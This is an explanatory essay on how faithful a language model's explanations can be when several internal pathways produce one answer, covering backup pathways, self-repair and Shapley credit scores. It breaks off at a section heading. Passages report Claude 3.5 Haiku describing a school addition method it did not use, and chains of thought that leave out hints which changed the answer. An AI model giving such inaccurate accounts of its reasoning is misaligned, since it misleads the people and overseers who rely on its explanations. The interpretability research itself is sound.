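# What counts as a faithful explanation when several internal pathways produce a language model's answer

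## What makes an explanation faithful when several pathways lead to one answer?

If a language model answers "27 + 48 =" with 75 and someone asks how it got there, its explanation usually describes a single route: add the units, carry the one, add the tens. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, rather than merely sounding convincing. That definition works well enough when the model uses one route, but a network can have several running at once, and then it is not obvious what the explanation has to match. It might have to match the route that contributed most to the answer, all of the routes, or any one of them. Or it might only have to let a reader predict what the model will do, without matching any route.

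People already rely on such explanations. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In 21.7% of the papers, the central method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's internal computation. The share was 40% among the 35 medical papers.

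### How a transformer computes an answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the running state here, for every token in the text. A stack of layers updates this state. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Heads and MLPs both read the running state and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model turns the state at the final position into a score for every possible next token, and it normally writes a token with a high score.

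Parallel pathways are possible because the model adds its components' outputs together. If two components in different layers both write something that favours 75, the final state holds both contributions, and each raises the score for 75. Later components also read what earlier ones wrote, so a component can build on another's output, or write nothing because another has already supplied the answer.

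*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a graph whose nodes are the network's components. An edge runs from one component to another if the output of the first feeds the second. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out a given task. A pathway is a set of components that together carry information from the prompt to the answer, so one circuit may contain several pathways.

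### Reasoning written before the answer, and explanations requested afterwards

The word "explanation" covers two kinds of text with different causal relations to the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes them by the order of sampling. Let x be the prompt and y the answer. When a user requests an explanation afterwards, the model first draws y from p(y | x) and then draws an explanation z from p(z | x, y). With a chain of thought, the model first draws reasoning text r from p(r | x) and then draws the answer from p(y | x, r).

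An explanation that the model writes after its answer cannot have affected that answer. It can only report on the answer, and the model may compute the two quite differently. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that the pathways that produce an answer may not even share parameters with those that produce its explanation.

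The text r is different because the model reads it before answering, so it can be part of the cause. But the prompt can still affect the answer through routes that bypass the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a misleading hint is added to the prompt and the answer switches to match it, while the chain of thought stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. The paper accordingly sets three requirements for a faithful chain of thought. It must carry the information relevant to the answer, it must play a causal role in producing the answer, and there must be no shortcut from prompt to answer around it. Taken strictly, the last requirement is a severe position on parallel pathways, since it rules out a model that works out a sum in writing but would have recalled the result anyway.

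Researchers also disagree about whether the chain of thought is an explanation at all. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Levy and colleagues for the view that it is better understood as an "externalized computational state", more like scratch paper than a message. It also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing reasoning long after their answer is settled.

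### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual definitions go back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either property without the other, and the danger lies in one that is plausible but unfaithful. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

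Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against taking usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights words in its input. When the model's answer is correct, the system highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users would soon make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but they would learn nothing true about what drove the model. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgements of quality kept out of any test of faithfulness, since people who could tell by reading whether an explanation was faithful would not need it.

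Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness refers to *the* reasoning process, which presupposes that there is one. They ask what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two of them, and find no standard answer in the literature. They do find a set of working assumptions behind existing tests, which they describe without endorsing. One of these, the Model Assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.

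The Model Assumption is harder to defend when different pathways can produce the same answer. If one model answers sums only by recall and another only by computing them, but they agree on every sum they are given, the assumption implies that they reason identically. A method that reported recall for one and computation for the other would then count as unfaithful because it had correctly distinguished them.

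In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that explanations of a model have a single target. This "ur-explanation" is an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the internal structures it has learned. On their account, an explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies match the model's at each layer. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which measures only whether the explanation and the model produce the same outputs.

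Even if there is only one true account of how a model reached its answer, that account may include several pathways. If the model both recalled the answer and computed it, an ordinary English sentence that mentions only one of these is incomplete. (Such a sentence also doesn't specify any activations, so the layer-by-layer test doesn't apply to it as it stands.) The dispute is then about how much of the process an explanation has to cover, rather than whether it matches the process.

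### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can fall short in soundness or in completeness, two terms that Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed from formal logic in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"). It is complete if it covers all of the system ("the whole truth") or, in the looser sense that most later authors need, leaves out nothing important. For example, if a program adds up weighted features, explaining it with a handful of if-then rules makes the explanation less sound. An explanation that lists only five of the fifteen similar users a program relied on is less complete.

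Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people explanations of a music recommender that varied in soundness and completeness. Completeness helped participants understand the recommender more than soundness did, although participants lost trust in explanations with very low soundness. Because the study was small and a music recommender has little in common with a language model, it only weakly suggests that omissions make explanations less helpful to readers.

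Barez and colleagues use "sound" differently, for reasoning that meets the proper standards of logic or law. If a model reasons badly but describes that reasoning accurately, its explanation is unsound in their sense but sound in Kulesza and colleagues' sense. From here on, "sound" has the older meaning, from Kulesza and colleagues.

When pathways run in parallel, an explanation that names one real pathway and omits another is sound but incomplete. Researchers disagree about whether it is also unfaithful. Barez and colleagues treat completeness as part of faithfulness and say that a faithful explanation "identifies all causally important factors" and correctly describes how they relate. They add that a model's computation is spread over many components while its text is a single sequence, so one narrative can capture at most one of many simultaneous pathways. If they are right on both points,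 a short explanation of a model with two important pathways will almost inevitably be unfaithful. *State over Tokens* (2025) also lists incompleteness as one reason reasoning text is not reliably faithful.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that a natural-language explanation is a compressed account and can't reasonably be expected to include every influential factor, and that some reported unfaithfulness may only be incompleteness. On this view, an explanation should give as much detail as an outside observer needs to reproduce the model's prediction.

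The camps disagree less than the titles suggest. Barez and colleagues, like the other camp, do not ask for a one-to-one record of the computation. The camps disagree about explanations that omit a factor that influenced the answer. Settling such a case requires knowing how much influence the factor had, which for parallel pathways depends on how they combine.

### Four arrangements of two pathways

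Researchers find out what a pathway does by ablating it, which means switching it off and seeing what changes. They replace its activity with zeros, noise, or activity recorded on a slightly altered prompt. The value function v(S) measures how well the model produces its answer when only the pathways in the set S are active. Here, 0 means no better than with every pathway off, and 1 means as well as the intact model. Two pathways, P and Q, can be on or off in four combinations. The numbers below are illustrative.

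| Active pathways | Additive | Both needed | Either sufficient | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P only | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q only | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P and Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues describe three ways pathways can combine as logic gates, which they name ADDER, AND and OR. In an ADDER gate, each pathway contributes its share regardless of the other, so it is natural to say that P contributed 60% of the effect. In an AND gate, the model needs both pathways and neither has any effect alone, as when one pathway finds which person a question is about and another looks up that person's birthplace. In an OR gate, either pathway suffices, so the two are redundant. Ablating P or Q alone changes nothing, but ablating both removes the answer.

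Redundancy is the arrangement that upsets familiar tests. A common way of checking a chain of thought is to delete a step and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the step looks decorative. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which relies on this method, concedes its weak point. With k independent lines of reasoning, each sufficient for the answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so a model that genuinely reasons along several lines would appear not to be reasoning at all. (The bound holds only if the lines share no steps. A step common to all of them would bring them all down.)

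In the backup arrangement, Q contributes little in the normal run and takes over when someone ablates P. A redundant Q, by contrast, writes the answer into the running state even while P is working. The table doesn't record this difference, so the backup column is the same as the one for "either sufficient". A backup that only partly replaces P might score 0.7 in the row for Q alone, but so might a weaker redundant pathway.

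A different experiment can distinguish a redundant Q from a backup Q. The experimenter ablates P while holding Q at the activity it had in the normal run. Q then still delivers the answer if it is redundant, but not if it is a backup. So the value of "Q only" depends on whether the rest of the network may react to the ablation, and an author who reports v(S) needs to specify whether it may. Chen and colleagues do not include backup as a separate case among their three gates, and they report that OR gates in real circuits typically link "multiple backup paths for the same function".

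Whether two pathways in the same network count as redundant can also depend on the measure used. Suppose that with both pathways off, the correct token trails its nearest rival by 1 point, and that P and Q each add 1.5 points to its score. Either pathway alone puts the correct token ahead by 0.5, and both together put it ahead by 2. If v records whether the top-scoring token is correct, either pathway is sufficient. If v records the lead in points, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each pathway adds 0.5 and the arrangement is additive. Chen and colleagues list three measures in current use for circuits: differences in token scores, distance between whole probability distributions, and accuracy on the task.

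### A sum with three pathways

A small example combines two of these arrangements. It is fictional, although it borrows its ingredients from a case that Barez and colleagues retell, in which researchers traced how a real model added two numbers. A model sees "27 + 48 =" and answers 75. The sum is a familiar one, and three pathways bear on it:

- A recalls the result as a stored fact.
- B estimates the size of the answer and places it between 68 and 77.
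- C computes the last digit, which is 5.

Pathway A gives the answer on its own. B leaves ten candidates and C leaves every number that ends in 5, so neither is enough alone, but together they give 75, the only number from 68 to 77 that ends in 5. So v(S) = 1 if S contains A or contains both B and C, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

| Active pathways | v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| B only | 0 |
| C only | 0 |
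| A only | 1 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

Suppose pathways A, B and C are all active in the normal run, so none is merely a backup. B and C produce the answer only together, and as a pair they are redundant with A. A set of pathways is sufficient if it produces the answer when all others are ablated. The smallest sufficient sets here are A alone and B with C.

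The model could plausibly explain its answer to 27 + 48 by saying "I remembered it" or "I worked it out digit by digit". "I remembered it" is true of A but omits B and C. "Digit by digit" suggests the method taught in school, which is to add the units, carry the one and add the tens. C resembles the units step, but B works with rough magnitude and doesn't process the tens digit as such. The second explanation is therefore unsound if read strictly, though a generous reader will take it to mean loosely that the model computed the answer rather than remembered it.

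### Four standards

There are at least four ways to decide whether explanations like these are faithful. They come from several authors' positions. No published taxonomy lists them together, and the names used here are only for convenience.

1. Dominant pathway: an explanation is faithful if it describes the pathway with the largest credit score, a credit score being any number that states how much one pathway contributed to the answer.
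2. Threshold: an explanation is faithful if it mentions every pathway whose credit score exceeds a set level.
3. Sufficient pathway: an explanation is faithful if it names any one set of pathways that would produce the answer with all others ablated.
4. Behavioural: an explanation is faithful if it lets a reader predict what the model does, whatever happens inside.

Among existing tests, the closest to the dominant-pathway standard is one by Wiegreffe and colleagues, though it examines words in the prompt rather than internal pathways. As Parcalabescu and Frank describe it, an explanation fails if the input feature that mattered most for the answer was not the one that mattered most for the explanation. Barez and colleagues come closest to the threshold standard by requiring all causally important factors, but they give no numerical cutoff for "important".

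The sufficient-pathway standard most closely resembles the definition of faithfulness in circuits research, where a circuit is faithful if it can perform the task in isolation. Chen and colleagues observe that when two identical pathways feed an OR gate, finding either one is enough to meet this definition. They regard this as a defect to repair, since a circuit with only one of the pathways omits a mechanism that the model has.

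Behavioural standards have the longest history. Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation, proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim in 2017, in which people try to predict a model's decision from the input and the explanation, without access to the model. The "sufficient detail" of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* is the same idea in a different role. Parcalabescu and Frank object to calling such tests measures of faithfulness. They argue that comparing a model's outputs with one another establishes only that the outputs are consistent, and that they could be consistent even if the answer and the explanation came from unrelated computations.

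Whether "I remembered it" and "I worked it out digit by digit" are faithful depends on which of the four standards we apply. Under the dominant-pathway standard, it depends on how we divide credit among A, B and C. One method is the Shapley value, which averages what each pathway adds over every order of switching them on, but other methods give different numbers. The threshold standard requires the same numbers and a cut-off. The sufficient-pathway standard doesn't require dividing credit, but someone has to decide whether "digit by digit" refers to B and C at all. The behavioural standard depends on what the reader predicts from the explanation. Someone who believes "I remembered it" may expect the model to fail on a sum it has never seen, but the model might well get that sum right if B and C are working.

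## Do language models reach answers by several pathways at once?

Language models do reach answers by several pathways at once, but the best-documented pathways are seldom alternative ways of reaching the same answer. The clearest case is addition, where two pathways each supply part of the answer. Backup pathways are also well studied. There is the least evidence for pathways that are redundant when the model runs normally.

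### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The example of 27 + 48 is based on an Anthropic study, which Barez and colleagues cite as a case of a model leaving shortcuts out of its explanation. The researchers gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and traced how it reached 95. They divided its activity into features, patterns of activity that each respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly the features influenced one another and the answer.

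The graph contained two main pathways:

- The rough-size pathway starts from features for adding a number near 57. These feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92.
- The last-digit pathway starts from features for adding a number that ends in 9. These feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums that end in 5.

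The model then combines the two results. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. If the model in effect picks the nearest number with the right last digit, any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer, so the rough-size pathway does not need to be precise.

These pathways complement each other. If v(S) records whether the model gets the sum right, both are needed, like B and C in the example. If v(S) records how far 95 scores above the other answers, each pathway may raise it alone, since each rules out some wrong answers.

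An intervention on a different prompt supports this picture. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in some academic citations, where the model has to work out a year from a journal's volume number. In one example, the citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The last digit changed to match 9 + 9 and the decade stayed the same, as we would expect if size and last digit come from separate pathways.

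When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as when the model was given only the sum, so the change of wording does not account for the mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process.

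In the attribution graph for 36 + 59, both pathways contain a lookup step. The model appears to have memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5 and to use that fact inside a calculation. The graph does not show it recalling 36 + 59 = 95 as a single fact, although Barez and colleagues could give that impression when they describe the model as using lookup-table features alongside features that calculate.

The researchers checked when the addition features were active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but they traced only a few sums in full. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) describes this kind of tracing as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. It is less clear how far the account extends to other models, which may add differently. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that some neurons in Meta's Llama-2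 hold partial results during arithmetic, including carried values. That is closer to the school method that Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to use, but the two results don't conflict, because the Llama-2 finding concerns models that write out their reasoning.

The Anthropic researchers also found pathways that push towards a wrong answer, which none of the four arrangements covers. Given (4 + 5) * 3, the model correctly produced 27. The features for 4 + 5 helped by supplying the intermediate result, 9, but they also raised the score for 9 as the final answer. When a set of components has both effects on the same prompt, its overall contribution is the balance of the two.

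### Answering from the question and from the written reasoning

A chain of thought makes another kind of parallelism possible, because the model can draw its answer from the question, from the text it has just written, or from both. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Llama-2 7B, a model now several generations old, using reasoning problems about made-up systems of categories. For example, if every dax is a wug and every wug is blue, is a dax blue? Because the categories are invented, the model cannot answer from memory.

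Dutta and colleagues report that several pathways generate the answer in parallel, some drawing on the question and others on the written chain of thought. Attention heads that move information from one category to a related one appear mainly in the first half of the network, and heads that write the answer appear in the second half. *Opening the Black Box* describes a similar pattern, in which a model computes an answer directly from the question while also following the written steps, and the two processes converge in later layers.

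A researcher would have to measure v(S) for each pathway alone and for both together to find out how these pathways combine. Barez and colleagues reasonably treat the result as direct evidence of parallel processing, but it does not establish redundancy. They caution that findings from a model of this size may not fully carry over to larger ones.

Jia and Mu provide behavioural evidence from a newer model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. They took problems that the model had solved correctly in several written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, only 3.9% of the continuations carried the error through to a wrong answer. In 94.5%, the model reached the right answer without commenting on the altered step.

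The model must therefore be able to solve an easy problem without that step. It might work from the question, or from earlier steps that are still intact. Either could be a redundant pathway or a backup, and we can't tell which from the outputs alone. The model depended much more on what it had written when the problems were harder. When Jia and Mu made the same kind of numerical change in multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, a more difficult benchmark, 64.5% of continuations followed the error. A model may therefore have an alternative pathway for only some problems.

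### Counting and copying in Pythia 70M

Pythia 70M, a very small research model, can continue a numbered list. After items labelled 1, 2 and 3, it predicts 4. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) reports that Marks and colleagues found this behaviour combines two mechanisms. A general succession mechanism promotes the next item in a sequence, and a more specific one, induction, copies elements of lists that appeared earlier in the text.

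Mueller calls the behaviour the intersection of copying and succession, which suggests that the two pathways cooperate. Copying alone would favour numbers already in the text, so it is unlikely to produce 4 in a passage whose only list has reached 3. That is evidence against each pathway being enough by itself. But the description fits both an additive arrangement, in which succession might be enough by itself and copying adds to the score, and one in which the model needs both pathways.

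The case also shows that a pathway's apparent length depends on what researchers measure. In the circuit that Marks and colleagues drew, the succession feature in layer 3 had no inputs. Their method selected components by their effect on the model's final prediction. Mueller repeated the analysis but measured effects on the succession feature itself. He found a chain that ran from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number lists, to detectors of increasing sequences. The first circuit had omitted the early stages of this chain because they had too little measurable effect on the output.

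### Self-repair after ablation

Backup pathways have the most experimental support. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

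McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and they traced this to two reactions. First, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 made up part of the loss. Second, some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the preferred token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. For layers in the middle of the network, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. (The paper also gives a figure of 92% for one layer, but this is the share of variance that compensation explains, not the share of the score restored.)

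Only the first reaction looks like a backup pathway. Rushing and Nanda (2024) illustrate the second with an example in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Suppose one component adds 10 points to a token's score and a later component responds by subtracting 7. The intact model gains 3 points. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 rather than 10. The 7-point difference counts as "repair", although no other component has supplied the answer. In McGrath and colleagues' model, this second reaction made up a larger share of the response in deeper layers, and almost all of it by layer 23 of 32. Their 70% therefore overstates what backup pathways contributed.

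Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text and when they ablate a single attention head instead of a whole layer. They used models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, with a million tokens of text for many of the experiments. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of every family. The repair was usually partial, and its size varied so much from token to token that they don't give an overall figure for the share restored. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, and the model did better without the head.

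Part of the repair came from a rescaling step that carries no information about the answer, so some self-repair needs no second pathway. Before a transformer scores the possible next tokens, it divides its running state by a number proportional to the state's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains has a larger effect on the scores. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling contributes around 30%, but they describe that figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the repair. They advise against reading much into the exact number.

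Rushing and Nanda offer a tentative explanation for the part of self-repair that involves other heads. Several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one doing it and writing a signal that keeps the others inactive. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal disappears and a later head does the job. This would explain why a model has backups even though no head is ablated in normal use. Rushing and Nanda note evidence against this as a general theory, including that some basic kinds of head do not seem to have backups.

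The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which revisits a well-known task for GPT-2 small. The model has to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads normally help to write the name. Ablating all three changed the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated.

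Gong and colleagues also ran the experiment that distinguishes a backup from a redundant pathway. When they ablated the three main heads and held the heads they identified as backups at their normal activity, the correct name's lead fell sharply, so this is a fairly clean backup arrangement. Their method also found useful backup components in eight other models from six architecture families, so backups are unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-2.

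Layers can also counteract each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the running state in seven families of open models. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and the strength of the reversal depended on how much the previous layer had written. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore weaken the correction that follows, much as in Rushing and Nanda's example. But Patrawala and colleagues rightly distinguish this effect from self-repair, because they did not find the effect in GPT-2, which has well-documented backups.

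### Redundant pathways in the normal run

Mueller illustrates the difference between backups and redundancy with an example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If Suzy's rock breaks it first, Billy's is a backup, but if both hit at the same moment, the two are redundant. Mueller counts the Hydra effect and the backup heads in GPT-2 as examples of backups. He warns that ablating one component at a time can miss redundant causes, but concedes that nobody had yet shown such redundancy in a large language model. He writes that when several components push towards the same output, their effects generally add up, so each makes a measurable difference.

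Later work has not clearly overturned that caveat. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in real circuits typically link backup paths rather than paths that work simultaneously, and the heads that Gong and colleagues studied are also backups. Jia and Mu's results on easy maths problems are compatible with simultaneous redundancy but do not demonstrate it.

However, the caveat concerns only the size of effects on a score. Two pathways whose effects on the score add up can still be redundant when we ask only which answer the model gives. Such additive effects may well be common, and an explanation of why the model said 75 rather than 76 has to account for them. Mueller similarly notes that researchers usually start with continuous effects and then apply a cut-off, which turns them back into causes and non-causes.

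Some of the most quotable examples of redundancy are hypothetical. Barez and colleagues say that a model asked for the square root of 144 might simultaneously retrieve the fact that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a square-root algorithm and match the problem to similar ones in its training data, but they do not report tracing these three routes in any model. Their example of 24 ÷ 3, in which attention heads potentially recall the fact, place it in the 8 times table and compute the division at the same time, is also hypothetical.

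Barez and colleagues describe a test, which they credit to Lanham and colleagues, in which a model still answered 12 after someone deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from its written reasoning. Such a result would show that the model did not need that line, but not which internal pathways it used instead. Barez and colleagues suggest the Hydra effect as one cause, but McGrath and colleagues observed that effect after ablating layers, not after deleting written steps.

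The 27 + 48 example is also partly hypothetical. Pathways B and C closely resemble pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but pathway A, which recalls the whole sum, is an assumption.

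## How do Shapley values divide credit among pathways?

The dominant-pathway and threshold standards both depend on credit scores. For 27 + 48, the Shapley value gives two thirds of the credit to A (recall) and one sixth each to B (rough size) and C (last digit).

Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a payoff together should divide it when some contribute more than others. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe a model's prediction in these terms. The players are the things an explanation might refer to, such as words or neurons, and the payoff is some quality of the prediction, such as whether it is correct. Here the players are pathways and the payoff is v(S), which for 27 + 48 is 1 only when A is on or when B and C are both on.

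### Averaging over orders

Suppose an experimenter starts with every pathway off and switches them on one at a time. What a pathway adds is the rise in v when it comes on, and this depends on which pathways are already on. C adds 1 if B is on and A is off, and it adds nothing otherwise. Since there is no reason to prefer one order, the Shapley value averages over all of them. With n pathways there are n! orders, and the score of pathway i is

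φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of pathways that come before i in the order, and P ∪ {i} is the same set with i included. Three pathways have six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
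| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A gets all the credit in the four orders where it comes on before B and C are both on, because it then supplies the answer by itself. In the other two orders, the credit goes to whichever of B and C comes on second and completes the pair. The orders are used only for averaging, since all three pathways are active together when the model runs normally.

Several orders can put the same pathways before i, so it is often quicker to go through sets instead:

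φ(i) = the sum, over every set S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

|S| is the number of pathways in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three pathways the fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set with one member, and 1/3 for the set of both others. So φ(A) = 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3. For B, the only set that counts is {C}, which has a weight of 1/6.

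### The four axioms

Many other rules can split the credit. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, as Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) note in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. Let N be the set of all pathways, and let φ(i, v) be pathway i's score when the payoff is v, with v = 0 when every pathway is off.

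- Efficiency: the scores add up to the payoff of the full set. The sum of φ(i, v) over all i equals v(N).
- Symmetry: two pathways get the same score if they are interchangeable. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φ(i, v) = φ(j, v).
- Null player: a pathway that never adds anything gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φ(i, v) = 0.
- Linearity: if the payoff is a weighted sum of two payoffs, each score is the same weighted sum of the two scores. For any numbers a and b, φ(i, av + bw) = aφ(i, v) + bφ(i, w).

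Linearity means, for example, that a pathway's score for average performance on a hundred arithmetic problems is the average of its scores on the individual problems.

The axioms alone give the scores for 27 + 48, without listing any orders. The payoff v equals v1 + v2 − v3, where v1 is 1 whenever A is on, v2 is 1 whenever B and C are both on, and v3 is 1 only when all three are on. Subtracting v3 corrects for counting the full set twice. Under v1, B and C are null players, so A gets 1. Under v2, A is a null player and the other two are interchangeable, so B and C get 1/2 each. Under v3, all three are interchangeable and get 1/3 each. By linearity, A's score is 1 + 0 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B and C each score 0 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

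Symmetry, the null-player condition and additivity (the part of linearity that concerns sums) are not enough to single out the Shapley value, because doubling every Shapley value would satisfy them too. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say these three conditions are enough, and mention efficiency only as a further property. The argument also needs efficiency, which requires the shares to add up to the total. Efficiency is the easiest condition to question for explanations. Players who have earned money together have to share out exactly that sum, but it is less clear that the influence of several pathways on one answer has to add up to a fixed total.

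### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and responsibility scores

Three other measures give different scores for the same sum:

| Measure | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The leave-one-out score for pathway i is v(N) minus the value of v when only that pathway is off. Here the model would still get the sum right if any one pathway failed, so every pathway scores zero. That is useful to an engineer who wants to remove a component, but as a division of credit it implies that no pathway produced the answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky raise the same objection for two representations that play an identical role when the model needs only one of them. Both get a leave-one-out score of zero, but their Shapley values are equal and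 above zero.

With n pathways, each comes last in 1/n of all orders, and in those orders it adds its leave-one-out score. The Shapley value therefore includes the leave-one-out score with a weight of 1/n. In the additive arrangement, P adds 0.6 whether or not Q is on, so both measures give it 0.6. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore go too far when they conclude that the two measures cannot coincide except in a degenerate case. The measures differ when a pathway's contribution depends on which others are active.

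The Banzhaf value averages what a pathway adds over every set of the other pathways, with equal weight for each set. This is the pathway's expected contribution if a fair coin toss decides whether each of the others is on. A adds 1 to three of the four possible sets (the empty set, {B} and {C}), so it gets 3/4. B adds 1 only to {C}, and C adds 1 only to {B}, so each gets 1/4. The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, the null-player condition and linearity, but not efficiency, and here the scores add up to 5/4 rather than 1. Dividing them by 5/4 would give 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, but rescaling in this way can break linearity.

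Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's degree of responsibility, from 2004, comes from the study of causation. Applied to pathways, it is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other pathways that an experimenter must ablate before the answer depends on pathway i. If a committee votes 11 to 0, five members would have to change sides before any one remaining vote was decisive, so each member has a responsibility of 1/6. After a vote of 6 to 5, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1. In the sum, A becomes decisive once B is off, and B and C both become decisive once A is off, so k is 1 for all three and each gets 1/2. The measure depends only on the fewest ablations that make a pathway decisive, so A and B score the same even though A is decisive in three situations and B in only one.

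Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores are closely related. Suppose each of the other pathways is on with probability p, independently of the rest. A makes a difference unless B and C are both on, so its probability of making a difference is 1 − p². B makes a difference only when C is on and A is off, so its probability is p(1 − p). At p = 1, when all the other pathways are on, both probabilities are 0, which are the leave-one-out scores. At p = 1/2, they are 3/4 and 1/4, the Banzhaf values. Averaged over every p from 0 to 1, they are 2/3 and 1/6, the Shapley values. Guillermo Owen established the general form of this result in 1972.

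These three measures disagree because they make different assumptions about which other pathways are active. Leave-one-out has the apparent advantage of starting from the normal run, where every pathway is active, but removing any one redundant pathway from that run makes no difference. To give redundant pathways credit, a measure has to consider runs in which some of the others are already off. How much weight those runs deserve depends on what someone wants to know, and the Shapley axioms settle the weighting only for people who accept all of them.

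### The cost of computing the scores

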